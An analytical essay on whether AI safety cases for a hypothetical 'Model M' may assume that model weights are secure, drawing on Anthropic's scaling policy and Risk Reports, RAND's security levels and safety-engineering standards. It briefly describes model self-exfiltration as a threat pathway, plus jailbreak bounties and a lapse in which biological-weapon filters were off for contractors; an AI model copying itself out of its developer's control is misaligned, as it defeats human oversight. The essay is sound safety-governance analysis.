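Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, version 2.2, which took effect the month the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3, changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it means that a safety case relying on ASL-3 security can no longer claim protection against the newly excluded insiders. Anyone who had cited an earlier version would need to check whether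 their argument still worked.

Anthropic offers a good deal of evidence about the design of its security. It had added more than 100 controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which matters because the files are so large. Another gives employees temporary access only after they state a reason and a second person approves. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of the staff, and the company had expected to need 5–10%. It held several security certifications and had hired outside experts to audit the initial design and carry out simulated attacks.

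Anthropic gives much less evidence of how well the controls worked. It reports that auditors made important suggestions but doesn't describe them, and it doesn't publish the results of the simulated attacks. It calls the limits on outgoing data preliminary, lists reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next steps, and says it has not achieved "total assurance". These admissions make the document more credible, but an outside reader still cannot judge how likely a theft is, even by the attackers in scope.

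### A policy that asks for an argument about theft

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, sets out what a developer should be able to show at each level of capability. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or through theft of its weights. The argument has to cover theft, so a developer that simply assumed its weights were secure would not meet the recommendation.

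Anthropic expects the argument to cover more attackers as models become more capable. At the lowest capability threshold, it expects the argument to require precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, the argument should also show that well-resourced teams are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which would probably take security at about level 4 of RAND's five-level scale. For models that could automate AI research, the argument should cover teams backed by leading states and malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. The argument for sufficiently capable models would therefore cover the attackers the company excluded in 2025.

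These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if one company paused to meet them while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For the first threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting the recommendation. For new kinds of weapon, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses of the model. For automated research, it plans ambitious projects to explore ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

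A reader therefore has to check which column of the policy a safety case relies on. Under the recommendation, the developer must argue that its weights are secure. The company's plan is a set of measures that might or might not be enough to support that claim.

### Theft as part of the February 2026 argument

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. In its chapter on known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, the company lists eight ways in which someone might get sustained help from a model under ASL-3, one of which it redacted. Most concern jailbreaks or customers with special access, and two begin with theft:

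- **Variant 5:** the person who wants the weapon steals the weights.
- **Variant 6:** someone else steals the weights and makes an unguarded version fairly widely available, and the person who wants the weapon uses that.

Variant 6 is the leak that Clymer and colleagues leave out. Anthropic judges it unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would then have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. For variant 5, Anthropic argues that theft would be very hard for most attackers.

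Anthropic treats weight security as an argued claim within its misuse argument. It concludes that the risk from its models in this category is "very low but not negligible". It also says its case about individuals and small teams is strong enough, including for risk through weight theft. It does not state the conclusion as conditional on the weights staying secure. Omitting that condition would be reasonable if the argument about theft were complete.

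The argument has two problems. The first is that "most attackers" is a count of attackers, while the risk depends on whether any of them succeeds. The thief in variant 6 could be a state or an employee with access to the weights, and the Anthropic report's security claim excludes both. The reason given in 2025 for excluding states does not apply to variant 6, because someone other than the thief builds the weapon.

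The second problem is that the company might not be able to shut the leaked model down. It might succeed if the thief sold access through a single website. But if the thief published the files and thousands of people downloaded them, the company would face the difficulty that Goemans and colleagues describe for open-source systems. Anthropic redacted part of its reasoning about variant 6, so it may have more reasons for confidence that the public cannot assess.

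A calculation with invented figures shows why the excluded attackers matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one of them steals M's weights, a 10% chance that the stolen copy then reaches people it would help, and a 1% chance that one of those people causes a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. That is 500 times the limit T of one in ten million, even if no criminal ever steals the weights. A developer could lower this estimate by showing that one of the three figures is much smaller, but a list of controls against criminals is not direct evidence about any of them.

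Anthropic also gives much more evidence about jailbreaks than about theft. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 outside hackers a month take part in the programme. It had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, and it admits that fixing the ones it found privately took longer than it had hoped. Readers can use these results to judge how well the safeguards are working.

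The report describes ten weight security controls and the purpose of each. The limit on outgoing data, for instance, should make copying several terabytes of weights slower and easier to detect, but the company does not disclose what the limit is. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 56 hours at ten megabytes a second, or in 23 days at one megabyte a second. The company has a good reason to withhold the figure, since publishing it might help an attacker, but without it or an outside expert's opinion, a reader cannot tell how much protection the control provides.

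Anthropic acknowledges that its argument depends on key assumptions and lists what it monitors in case they change. The list includes new jailbreaks, gaps in the filters, leaked customer credentials and whether its rewards for hackers are high enough. None of the items specifically concerns theft of the weights. Anthropic describes monitoring its systems for intrusions in the section on security, but it does not connect what it might find to the conclusion about weapons.

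### Weaker models and models with missing knowledge

Anthropic uses an inability argument for its less capable models, which it keeps under the lighter ASL-2 protections. It argues that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them, so this conclusion does not depend on the weights being secure.

In the chapter on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic rates the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, because it believes even its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not capable enough to help develop them. The summary of mitigations for this threat lists only continued monitoring of capabilities. This suggests that the conclusion would hold even if the model's weights were stolen.

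But in a note on the test results, Anthropic writes that it removed some material from the training data to reduce dangerous abilities, which somewhat lowered the model's performance. It says a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly undo the removal, in effect, by fine-tuning. This chapter concerns moderately well-resourced teams, some with expert support, so part of the inability argument depends on such teams not getting the weights. Anthropic discloses the facts that show this dependence but does not list weight security as a condition of the conclusion.

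### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is, an appendix again limits ASL-3 security to defending against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and excludes sophisticated insiders and states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. The company writes that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently keep such attackers out.

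This statement is franker than the one in the 2025 report, which excluded states mainly because they had little to gain. Here the company admits that its defences are not good enough. A reader who relies on the misuse conclusion therefore has to assume that these attackers do not try, or that nothing reaches other people if they succeed.

ai.rud.is also describes three reasons the company gives for expecting the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies in quality. Models are improving faster than defences, which gives attackers better tools. And as the company makes it harder to misuse or distil its models through the normal interface, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The third reason means that better safeguards could raise the probability of theft. In M's case, work that lowers the risk through the interface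 might raise the risk from stolen copies, so the developer should not estimate the two separately and assume that neither affects the other.

The report lists ten controls, as in February. According to ai.rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The public therefore cannot tell whether the caveats are trivial.

One incident in the report shows why such caveats matter. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, the filters that block biological weapons requests were off for all the outside contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had this access, across some 133 million exchanges, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. The company described these filters in its February report without knowing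 that they were off for this group. The incident did not involve weight theft, but it shows that a developer can list a control in a published report when that control has been failing for months. It is also relevant to C3 in the case by Clymer and colleagues, because the safeguards lapsed without any outsider removing them.

Two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is. Fable 5 has broader filters and is more widely available, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Because the models differ only in their safeguards, a thief who copied the public model's weights would also have the restricted model's. Cyberattacks are not among the four threats that the report formally assesses, so the company has no overall claim about cyber misuse for a theft to undermine, even though it restricted Mythos 5 because of the model's offensive cyber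 ability.

Weights could also leave without a human thief through self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to machines outside the company's control. The report's chapter on misaligned models includes this as one of its pathways. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August document, the company argues that it would detect such an escape and limit the harm. thezvi is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future attempts, and rejects its argument about limiting the harm. Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions by itself includes an appendix on weight security. The same security controls thus support at least two safety arguments, one about people and one about models, and the attackers have different abilities in each. A model that works inside the company may already have access that an outside thief would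 need months to get.

### The documents compared

In the table, an owner is a person or body that the company or authors name as responsible for keeping the premise supported. The last column gives what they say would follow if the weights got out.

| Document | Form of the premise | Attackers covered | Evidence shown | Named owner | Stated consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, misuse case (2025) | An unsupported judgement, labelled as evidence for C3 | Outsiders in general | One sentence of judgement | None | None for theft; if safeguards fail, the developer can restrict access |
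| Goemans and colleagues, cyber template (2024) | Part of the deployment context, for a full case to specify | None specified | None | None | None for theft; the developer revises the case if it finds new risks |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report (May 2025) | An argued claim, limited to most attackers | Criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted state attacks | Descriptions of controls, staffing, certifications and audits, without test results | No individual | A thief could bypass monitoring and safeguards |
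| Anthropic, scaling policy 3.4 (July 2026) | A claim that developers should argue for | Individuals and small teams at the lowest threshold, top states and insiders at the highest | Left to the Risk Reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for the policy as a whole | None specific to theft; later Risk Reports record changes in protections |
| Anthropic, Risk Report (February 2026) | An argued claim within the misuse argument | Most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders | Ten controls, with some details redacted | None for weight security; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | The company would try to shut down a widely available copy |
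| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as described by ai.rud.is | A claim with stated exclusions | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Ten controls, with caveats on six redacted | As in February | None reported |

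## Arguments for leaving weight security as an assumption

A developer might declare the security premise as an assumption simply because it has not thought much about theft. But there are also respectable reasons for doing it on purpose. M's developer could defend the choice on five grounds:

1. Weight security needs different experts and different evidence from the rest of the safety case.
2. Publishing the evidence would help attackers.
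3. A developer can reuse a conditional safety argument when its security arrangements change.
4. No available evidence could show that weights are secure against the strongest states, so requiring it would sink every case.
5. The risk of theft comes from possessing the weights and not from deploying the model, so it lies outside a claim about deployment.

A safety case that assumes weight security for these reasons supports only a conditional claim, that the deployment is safe enough if the weights stay secure. This limitation matters more the likelier theft is and the more harm it would cause.

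### What the conditional claim leaves undecided

Suppose M's developer has shown that the risk of a catastrophe during the deployment is 0.1% if the weights stay secure. Suppose also that the risk is 5% if someone steals them, and that the board will accept at most 0.5%. These invented figures are far larger than the ones used earlier, to keep the arithmetic readable. If *p* is the probability of theft, the overall risk is

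(1 − *p*) × 0.1% + *p* × 5% = 0.1% + *p* × 4.9%.

This stays below 0.5% only if *p* is below 0.4 ÷ 4.9, or about 8.2%. That figure isn't in the safety case, and the developer may never have calculated it. But a board that approves M based on the conditional claim is relying on theft being less likely than that.

| Probability of theft | Overall risk | Within the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | Yes |
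| 4% | 0.30% | Yes |
| 8.2% | 0.50% | Borderline |
| 20% | 1.08% | No |
| 50% | 2.55% | No |

The conditional claim is equally true in every row. Even perfect safeguards would only raise the tolerable probability of theft from 8.2% to 10%. The harm a stolen copy could do matters more. If the risk after a theft were 20% instead of 5%, the tolerable probability of theft would fall to about 2%. If the deployment lasts three years, 8.2% over the whole period is only about 2.8% a year.

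Developers' public commitments are hard to compare with a number like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' policies for managing severe risks, gave one developer 0% for quantitative standards on containing its models. That developer had promised to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and eventually for states. A reader cannot tell whether "extremely difficult" means a probability above or below 8.2%.

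### Different experts and different evidence

People who test M's safeguards try to get harmful help from it, while people who test its weight security examine servers and access records. A biologist who can tell whether M's answers would help someone make a weapon probably cannot judge the access controls.

Existing practice already separates safety from security. SCSC distinguishes a safety case from a security case, which justifies a system's security properties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores containment separately from the measures a developer applies at deployment. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) leaves preventing theft to a RAND study.

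One objection is that different experts can write different parts of the same argument. M's safety case already needs biologists, statisticians and software engineers. The developer could not leave the biological claims as assumptions just because the person who wrote about the filters is not a biologist.

A defender could reply that weight security, unlike the biology, covers the whole company, changes often, and supports the safety cases of several models at once. If each case contained its own account of weight security, the accounts would soon disagree, so it would be better to state the premise in M's safety case and support it in a separate security case. That is a sensible way to organise the work, but the premise is then an assumption only within the safeguards document, because the security case argues for it. If nobody writes the security case, the shortage of expertise explains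 why it is missing but gives the board no reason to think the weights are secure.

### Evidence that would help a thief

Evidence about weight security is sensitive. A report by hired attackers might describe how they got from a contractor's laptop to the servers that hold M's weights, and which weaknesses the developer has not fixed. An inventory of copies would show an attacker where to find the weights.

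The sensitivity of security evidence is a strong reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason not to have an argument, since a developer can show the evidence to reviewers in confidence. Buhl and colleagues expect that some safety cases will not be fully public. Developers already handle biological tests this way. They may withhold the questions and answers, which could help someone make a weapon, but they still have to run the tests.

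Some security information also helps defenders. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage recommends public funding for openly documented designs that let a company's staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to take its weights. Companies could then share solutions instead of working alone. He also notes that the internet company Cloudflare has published an account of how it protects its most sensitive material.

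The best reply in defense of the assumption is that every reviewer who receives the evidence is another person an attacker could target, and that outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers' verdict. Both points are true. They justify showing the details to few people and keeping them on well-guarded machines, but they don't justify a case that leaves even the board without any evidence.

### One safety argument for several security arrangements

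Suppose the developer runs M first on its own servers, then on rented cloud servers, and later on a government network with no internet connection. If the developer argues in the safety case only that M is safe enough while its weights are secure, it might keep that argument in all three settings and replace only the account of security.

Goemans and colleagues similarly hope that their template can serve as a building block for a full safety case. In 2024, they thought that a comprehensive case covering every risk over a frontier model's lifetime was not yet feasible. A developer who waited until it could support every premise might therefore never write down the parts it could support.

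However, a new security arrangement often also changes the safeguards. When M moves to the cloud company's machines, the developer has to ask who reads the monitoring logs. On the isolated government network, the developer may be unable to update the filters the same day or close a user's account. The conditional claim about M on its first servers might then be false on the others, even if nobody steals the weights.

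Engineers who reuse components have met this problem before. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, note that a factor that matters for safety in one system may not matter in another, and that unsystematic reuse has proved dangerous. They propose contracts that pair an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. Strong contracts must hold in every system the component is meant for, while weak contracts hold only in some. The paper demonstrates the method on software that two different construction machines use to move a lifting arm into a preset position.

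M's developer could do something similar. A strong contract might assume that the weights are secure and that every request passes through the filters, and guarantee a basic level of protection. A weak contract might also assume that logs reach the developer within an hour, and guarantee that staff will catch most persistent abusers. Whenever M moved somewhere new, someone would check which assumptions held there.

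Stating weight security as an explicit assumption makes the argument about safeguards much safer to reuse, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the argument about security. But this works only if somebody checks the assumption before relying on the guarantees. A developer can reuse the conditional claim just as easily if it also has evidence that the weights are secure.

### Security that nobody can demonstrate

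Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but takes their reasons seriously. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. States also have enormous resources. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. And no leading AI company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor when he wrote, so none could accept a security measure that, say, halved the speed of its research.

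Others who work on the problem are nearly as pessimistic about current security. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private companies may lack the resources or information to develop adequate protections alone. Anthropic's August 2026 report, described earlier, went further, stating that no frontier developer could currently keep the most capable attackers out. If a regulator demanded proof of security against such attackers, even the most careful developer would fail, and the regulator would have to reject every capable model or quietly stop enforcing the rule.

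But the difficulty of showing that weights are secure is not evidence that they are. An engineer who cannot show that a bridge would survive a flood should not assume that the river will never flood. If the experts are right that states can steal weights, the security assumption may well be false, and a board should worry more about an assumption that experts doubt than about one that nobody has examined. If every safety case fails because it cannot show that the weights are secure, those failures may accurately reflect the risk.

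The developer also needs less evidence than the defender suggests. In the example, it only has to show that the probability of theft is below 8.2%. That is still hard to show for a determined state, but the developer can use tests and audits to address criminals and ordinary insiders, and handle states separately by examining what would happen after a theft. If a state would keep the weights to itself, and the risk of a catastrophe would then be no more than 0.5%, a theft by that state could not push the overall risk over the limit, however likely the theft was. The developer would need evidence that the state would neither leak its copy nor use it to cause a catastrophe. That evidence may be hard to find, but the board would at least know what it was being asked to believe.

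Weight security may also improve. Brundage argues that weights are unusually good candidates for protection. Almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to them, even inside the company, and the files are so large that a data centre could limit how fast they leave. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet communication relies on, which companies routinely protect even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. He wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than training an equivalent one.

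His plan relied partly on confidential computing, hardware features that protect data while a processor is using it. He said the available features did not yet work for full-size models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. He wrote when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was new, and Anthropic's statement more than a year later suggests that the industry has still not reached his goal. *AI Security Priorities* proposes dedicated hardware to hold the weights, but acknowledges that this would not be a complete solution.

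For now, a developer has a defensible reason to leave security against the strongest states as an assumption, provided it tells the board that it cannot support the assumption and that many experts doubt it. That reason does not apply to criminal groups or the developer's own staff, because the developer can gather evidence about its security against them. The reason will also stop applying if better hardware arrives, so the developer should set a date to review the assumption.

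### Whether theft is part of the risk of deployment

Someone could steal M's weights as soon as training ends, even if the developer never offers M to the public. A defender can therefore argue that the risk of theft comes from training M, and that a safety case for deployment should deal only with what deployment changes. Some published wording is consistent with this argument. Goemans and colleagues claim that their model poses no unacceptable cyber risk "if deployed", and in Buhl and colleagues' illustration the system poses no unacceptable risk "in the deployment context".

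Whether the argument works depends on the top claim. M's developer could word it in two ways:

- **Total risk:** While M is deployed, the risk of serious misuse of M, including any copy, is below T.
- **Added risk:** Deploying M increases the risk of serious misuse by less than T.

If the claim is about total risk, the argument fails, because misuse of a stolen copy counts toward that risk wherever and whenever the thief got it. The wording used for M so far makes a claim about total risk.

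A claim about added risk is more favourable to the defender, because the developer can subtract the risk that would exist anyway. In the example, where T is 0.5%, the probability of theft might be 10% if M stays unreleased and 12% if the developer deploys it. Without deployment, the risk is 10% of 5%, or 0.50%. With deployment, it is 88% of 0.1% plus 12% of 5%, or about 0.69%. Deployment adds about 0.19 percentage points, so the claim about added risk is true even though the claim about total risk is false.

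Now suppose that deployment raises the probability of theft from 2% to 12%. The risk rises from 0.10% to 0.69%, an increase of 0.59 percentage points, and both claims are false. A developer who chooses the narrower wording therefore still needs a premise about how much deployment raises the probability of theft, though not about how likely theft is overall. Leaving theft out of the calculation assumes that deployment does not change that probability.

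There are good reasons to think that deploying a model raises the risk of its weights being stolen. To serve many customers, the developer has to load the weights onto many machines, perhaps in several data centres, each with its own staff, suppliers and network connections. Brundage notes that companies use most of their computing hardware to run models rather than train them. He also says that some companies have designed their public interfaces so badly that outsiders could steal parts of the models through them, though he thinks this is solvable. A public launch also shows potential thieves what the model can do.

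*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al.), however, links attackers' interest to a model's capabilities, which are the same before and after release. A capable intelligence service might hear about an unreleased model and prefer to take it early. A company that uses M heavily for its own research may already run it on thousands of chips. Deployment probably still raises the risk of theft, but these considerations are not enough to tell whether by one percentage point or ten. The developer would have to estimate the increase from its own plans, for example by counting the new sites and people that will have access to the weights.

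Other writers on safety cases define the subject broadly enough to include theft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) holds a deployed system responsible for a catastrophe that would have been unlikely without AI systems that "are part of or originate from" it. Weights stolen from the servers that answer M's customers clearly originate from the deployment, but the same weights stolen from a research machine arguably do not, though they could do just as much harm. If a developer relied on that distinction, the truth of its safety claim would depend on which machine the thief broke into. *Safety Cases* avoids this difficulty by asking developers to justify their claims about the deployment setting before they discuss the model's behaviour, and one of its examples of such a claim is that the weights "are secure from human actors". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes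 a safety case as covering a system from development through to post-deployment, which would include the time before anyone outside the company uses it.

The defender is right that once M has been trained, a board that rejects a deployment because of a risk that would remain anyway loses the benefits of M and gains little safety. But the board can also move the weights to fewer machines, take them offline or delete them. To weigh those options, it needs to know the risk of keeping the weights. If the deployment case leaves that risk out, and the company has no safety case for storing M, nobody will have assessed it.

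### Assumptions in security evaluations

Engineers in other fields approve systems based on unsupported assumptions, under rules about which assumptions they may make and who has to deal with them later. One set of rules comes from Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The vendor describes the threats to the product and states any assumptions about the operational environment, where the buyer will use the product. The vendor might assume that the administrators' consoles are in a restricted area, that users won't write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network.

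Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them, which is why Common Criteria permits assumptions only about the environment, never about the product's own behaviour. If an operating system needs a firewall in its environment, a separate team can evaluate the firewall, but its findings are not part of the operating system's evaluation. The final result gives assurance that the security problem is solved, on the explicit condition that the product satisfies its requirements and the environment achieves its objectives.

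The assumptions behind a security evaluation can be demanding. Microsoft's *Administering Windows 2000 Security* lists those behind that operating system's evaluation: authorised users act cooperatively in a benign environment, administrators are not hostile, and every other system Windows communicates with is under the same management. An ordinary office computer violates the last assumption when it opens a website run by another company. The Register (2002) complained that security certifications become doubtful in real-world conditions.

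That criticism is fair when applied to anyone who treated the certificate as a promise about every Windows computer. But the buyer received the list of assumptions, and Microsoft told administrators to ensure that their environment met them. Microsoft left this check to administrators because they could inspect their own buildings and it could not.

### Car parts designed before the car

Car manufacturing has a similar arrangement under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A chipmaker that supplies many carmakers cannot know which car each chip will end up in, so it develops the chip as a "safety element out of context". The standard's guidelines (ISO, 2018) have a clause on such elements, with examples for a system, a hardware component and a software component.

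The supplier first assumes what the car will require of the part and what the rest of the car will do. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier has to justify these assumptions, and it designs and tests the part against them. It then gives the carmaker a safety manual that sets out what the supplier guarantees about the part and what the carmaker must guarantee in return. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, likewise describes the manual as a statement of constraints and required activities for whoever integrates the part.

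The carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold for its own vehicle. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chipmaker Microchip, makes the company that integrates the component responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. According to Intertek, the supplier's safety argument is no longer valid if the carmaker violates one.

Intertek, a testing and inspection company, reports that most integration problems with such parts come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures, and that carmakers often neglect the manual that states those assumptions. Intertek gives no figures, and it sells advice on the subject. Still, if firms neglect assumptions in a manual written for them, a developer should not expect anyone to check an assumption that it has not addressed to anyone in particular.

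### Who checks the assumption for Model M

In both practices, the vendor or supplier does not know the buyer's circumstances, so it states assumptions that the buyer must make true before relying on the product. M's developer trains the model, guards the weights and runs the public service, so it has no buyer who could take responsibility for weight security. Customers who send requests through the interface cannot inspect the servers and receive no safety manual requiring them to.

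The developer might argue that M and its filters are the product, and that the servers and staff are the environment. Common Criteria would then allow the developer to make an assumption about them. But a product vendor makes such assumptions about sites that other people control. M's developer controls the sites itself, or chose the cloud company that does, and can collect evidence about them before deployment.

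The car standard supports the same conclusion. As Šljivo and colleagues explain, a safety element out of context can be part of an item but never the item itself, because an item performs a function of a whole vehicle. M's safeguards are comparable to a part, and the running service, with its servers, staff and weights, is comparable to the item. The top claim is about the running service, and at the item level the car industry requires somebody to have established that the assumptions are valid.

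The comparison would be much closer if the developer licensed M to a bank or government department that ran it on its own machines. The developer could then write a conditional safety case, list the security conditions in a manual, and require the customer to show that it met them before receiving the weights. For the public service, the corresponding handover happens inside the company. The team that wrote the safety case could give the security team the premise and its 8.2% limit, and ask for evidence before the board votes.

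## Arguments for making weight security a claim with its own evidence

Engineers who build safety equipment for railways, factories and power stations have also had to decide whether to assume that it is secure. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argued that they could no longer justify this assumption by citing specially made hardware and software or isolation from outside networks. Safety systems by then used ordinary commercial parts, and their supposed isolation was often a myth.

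### What changes when a safety case includes attackers

Bloomfield and colleagues tried their approach on an outline safety case, in the CAE style, for a device such as a smart sensor or a drug-delivery pump. The top claim was that the deployed device works as it should, which includes working safely. They considered how an attacker might affect each supporting claim and looked for security controls that could support the affected claims. They then worked out how those controls would affect the device's design, and repeated the process.

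| Part of the device's case | Without attackers | With attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Threats often left implicit | An explicit account of the attackers, their resources and any reliance on a guarded perimeter |
| Top claim | The device works safely | Two additions: the device keeps confidential information secret, and it does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
| Future events | The device copes with faults and other innocent changes | A further claim that someone detects malicious events and responds to them |
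| Supply chain | The delivered device matches the one the assessors tested | The same wording, with much closer scrutiny |
| Weaknesses | Flaws in the product | Also flaws from each stage of its life and each organisation involved |
| Configuration and training | Staff set up and use the device correctly | The same wording, with more detail about security |

The added claim about confidentiality is the closest to M's security premise. A traditional safety case already covers unauthorised changes to a device and loss of service, since either could hurt someone. It has less reason to cover confidentiality, because reading a pump's software does not in itself harm the patient. Bloomfield and colleagues added confidentiality because a device may contain something worth stealing, such as a control algorithm, and because stolen information can help with a later attack. Both reasons apply to M's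 weights. The weights also matter more to safety than a pump's software does, because a thief can use them directly to cause harm.

Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a significant portion of the safety case would have to address security explicitly. They based this on one simplified example. It shows that an author who has considered only accidents cannot tell which assumptions would still hold under attack, though it does not show how often attackers defeat real devices. Two of the three researchers worked for Adelard, which analyses such systems and makes software for writing assurance cases.

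In *Security-Informed Safety* (2017), Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues later applied the approach to smart devices, the small computerised instruments that monitor and control industrial plant. They wanted assessors to write down which attackers a device must withstand, and gave an example five-level scale. The lowest level is someone with no access to the system who runs attack programs other people wrote. The highest is an expert who can build new tools for the attack, rehearse it on a large test bed and influence expert insiders. They also called for an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy, because an attacker might falsify a test report or suppress a finding.

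### A test for what may be assumed

Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, used a much simpler object, a fast-food coffee cup. Their safety case assumed that the coffee could be between 80 and 100 degrees Celsius, hot enough to burn someone. It also assumed that the cup contained no toxic material, so that the case could concentrate on burns. The temperature assumption is reasonable whatever anyone intends, but the one about toxic material fails if somebody might poison the cups in storage. Bandur and colleagues therefore added claims about restricting access to the store, vetting the people who can enter it and protecting the packages from tampering.

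Both assumptions would be ovals in a GSN diagram. Four questions help to tell them apart, and can be put to any statement that a developer would like to assume:

1. Is it load-bearing? In other words, would the top claim lose its support if the statement were false?
2. Could a well-informed reviewer reasonably dispute it?
3. Does the developer have control over whether it is true?
4. Might it stop being true while the safety case is in force?

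If the safety case depends on a statement that nobody would dispute and that is unlikely to change, the developer may assume it, because the reviewer would learn nothing new from evidence. The developer may also assume a disputed statement about something it cannot control, provided it tells the people who can check, as a vendor does under Common Criteria. If the safety case depends on a disputable statement about something the developer controls, the developer should argue for it. Otherwise the reviewer has to guess at something the developer could have investigated. A statement that might change also needs a review date, whether the developer assumes it or argues for it.

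The temperature of the coffee is easy to justify as an assumption in a cup's safety case. Nobody doubts that fresh coffee can burn, the cup's manufacturer does not brew it, and water will keep boiling at about the same temperature. If the coffee is cooler than assumed, that only makes the cup safer.

Weight security is different because the safety case depends heavily on it and experts disagree about it. In the earlier example, the board could tolerate at most an 8.2% probability of theft. RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts for a report on protecting weights. Some thought that measures designed to stop criminal groups would keep out every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, and others thought this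 unnecessary or unrealistic. A developer that assumes its weights are secure takes a position in this dispute without giving its reasons.

The developer also has a good deal of control over weight security. It decides where to store M's weights, who can read them and how fast data can leave the servers. Only security against the strongest states is largely beyond its control, and the developer can state that part as an explicit assumption while arguing for the rest.

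The test's weak point is its second question, because a developer could call every objection unreasonable. One remedy is to ask several outside security specialists to each estimate the probability of theft. If some estimates are above 8.2% and others are below it, the dispute matters to the board's decision, and the developer should not settle it by assumption.

### Wording the claim for Model M

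Carmakers already have to write arguments of this kind, because ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, requires a security assurance case (Mohamad, 2023, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*). Mohamad's method, CASCADE, begins with the assets that need protection. M's developer could begin there too, and then specify the attackers, the period and the confidence it needs.

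The weights that need securing include the copy used to serve customers, backups, copies saved late in training, versions compressed to run on cheaper chips, and any version without refusal training that the developer keeps for tests. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

The developer could specify the attackers using RAND's five security levels, each of which corresponds to a category of attacker. RAND lists measures for each level and expects a system to keep the measures from lower levels.

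| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access logs, multifactor authentication, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval of sensitive access by several people, two independent layers of security |
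| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, mathematical checks of key hardware, eight independent layers |

RAND is more cautious about SL5 than the table shows. RAND describes SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations, and wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

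The period has to run from the end of training, not from the board's vote, until the safety case lapses.

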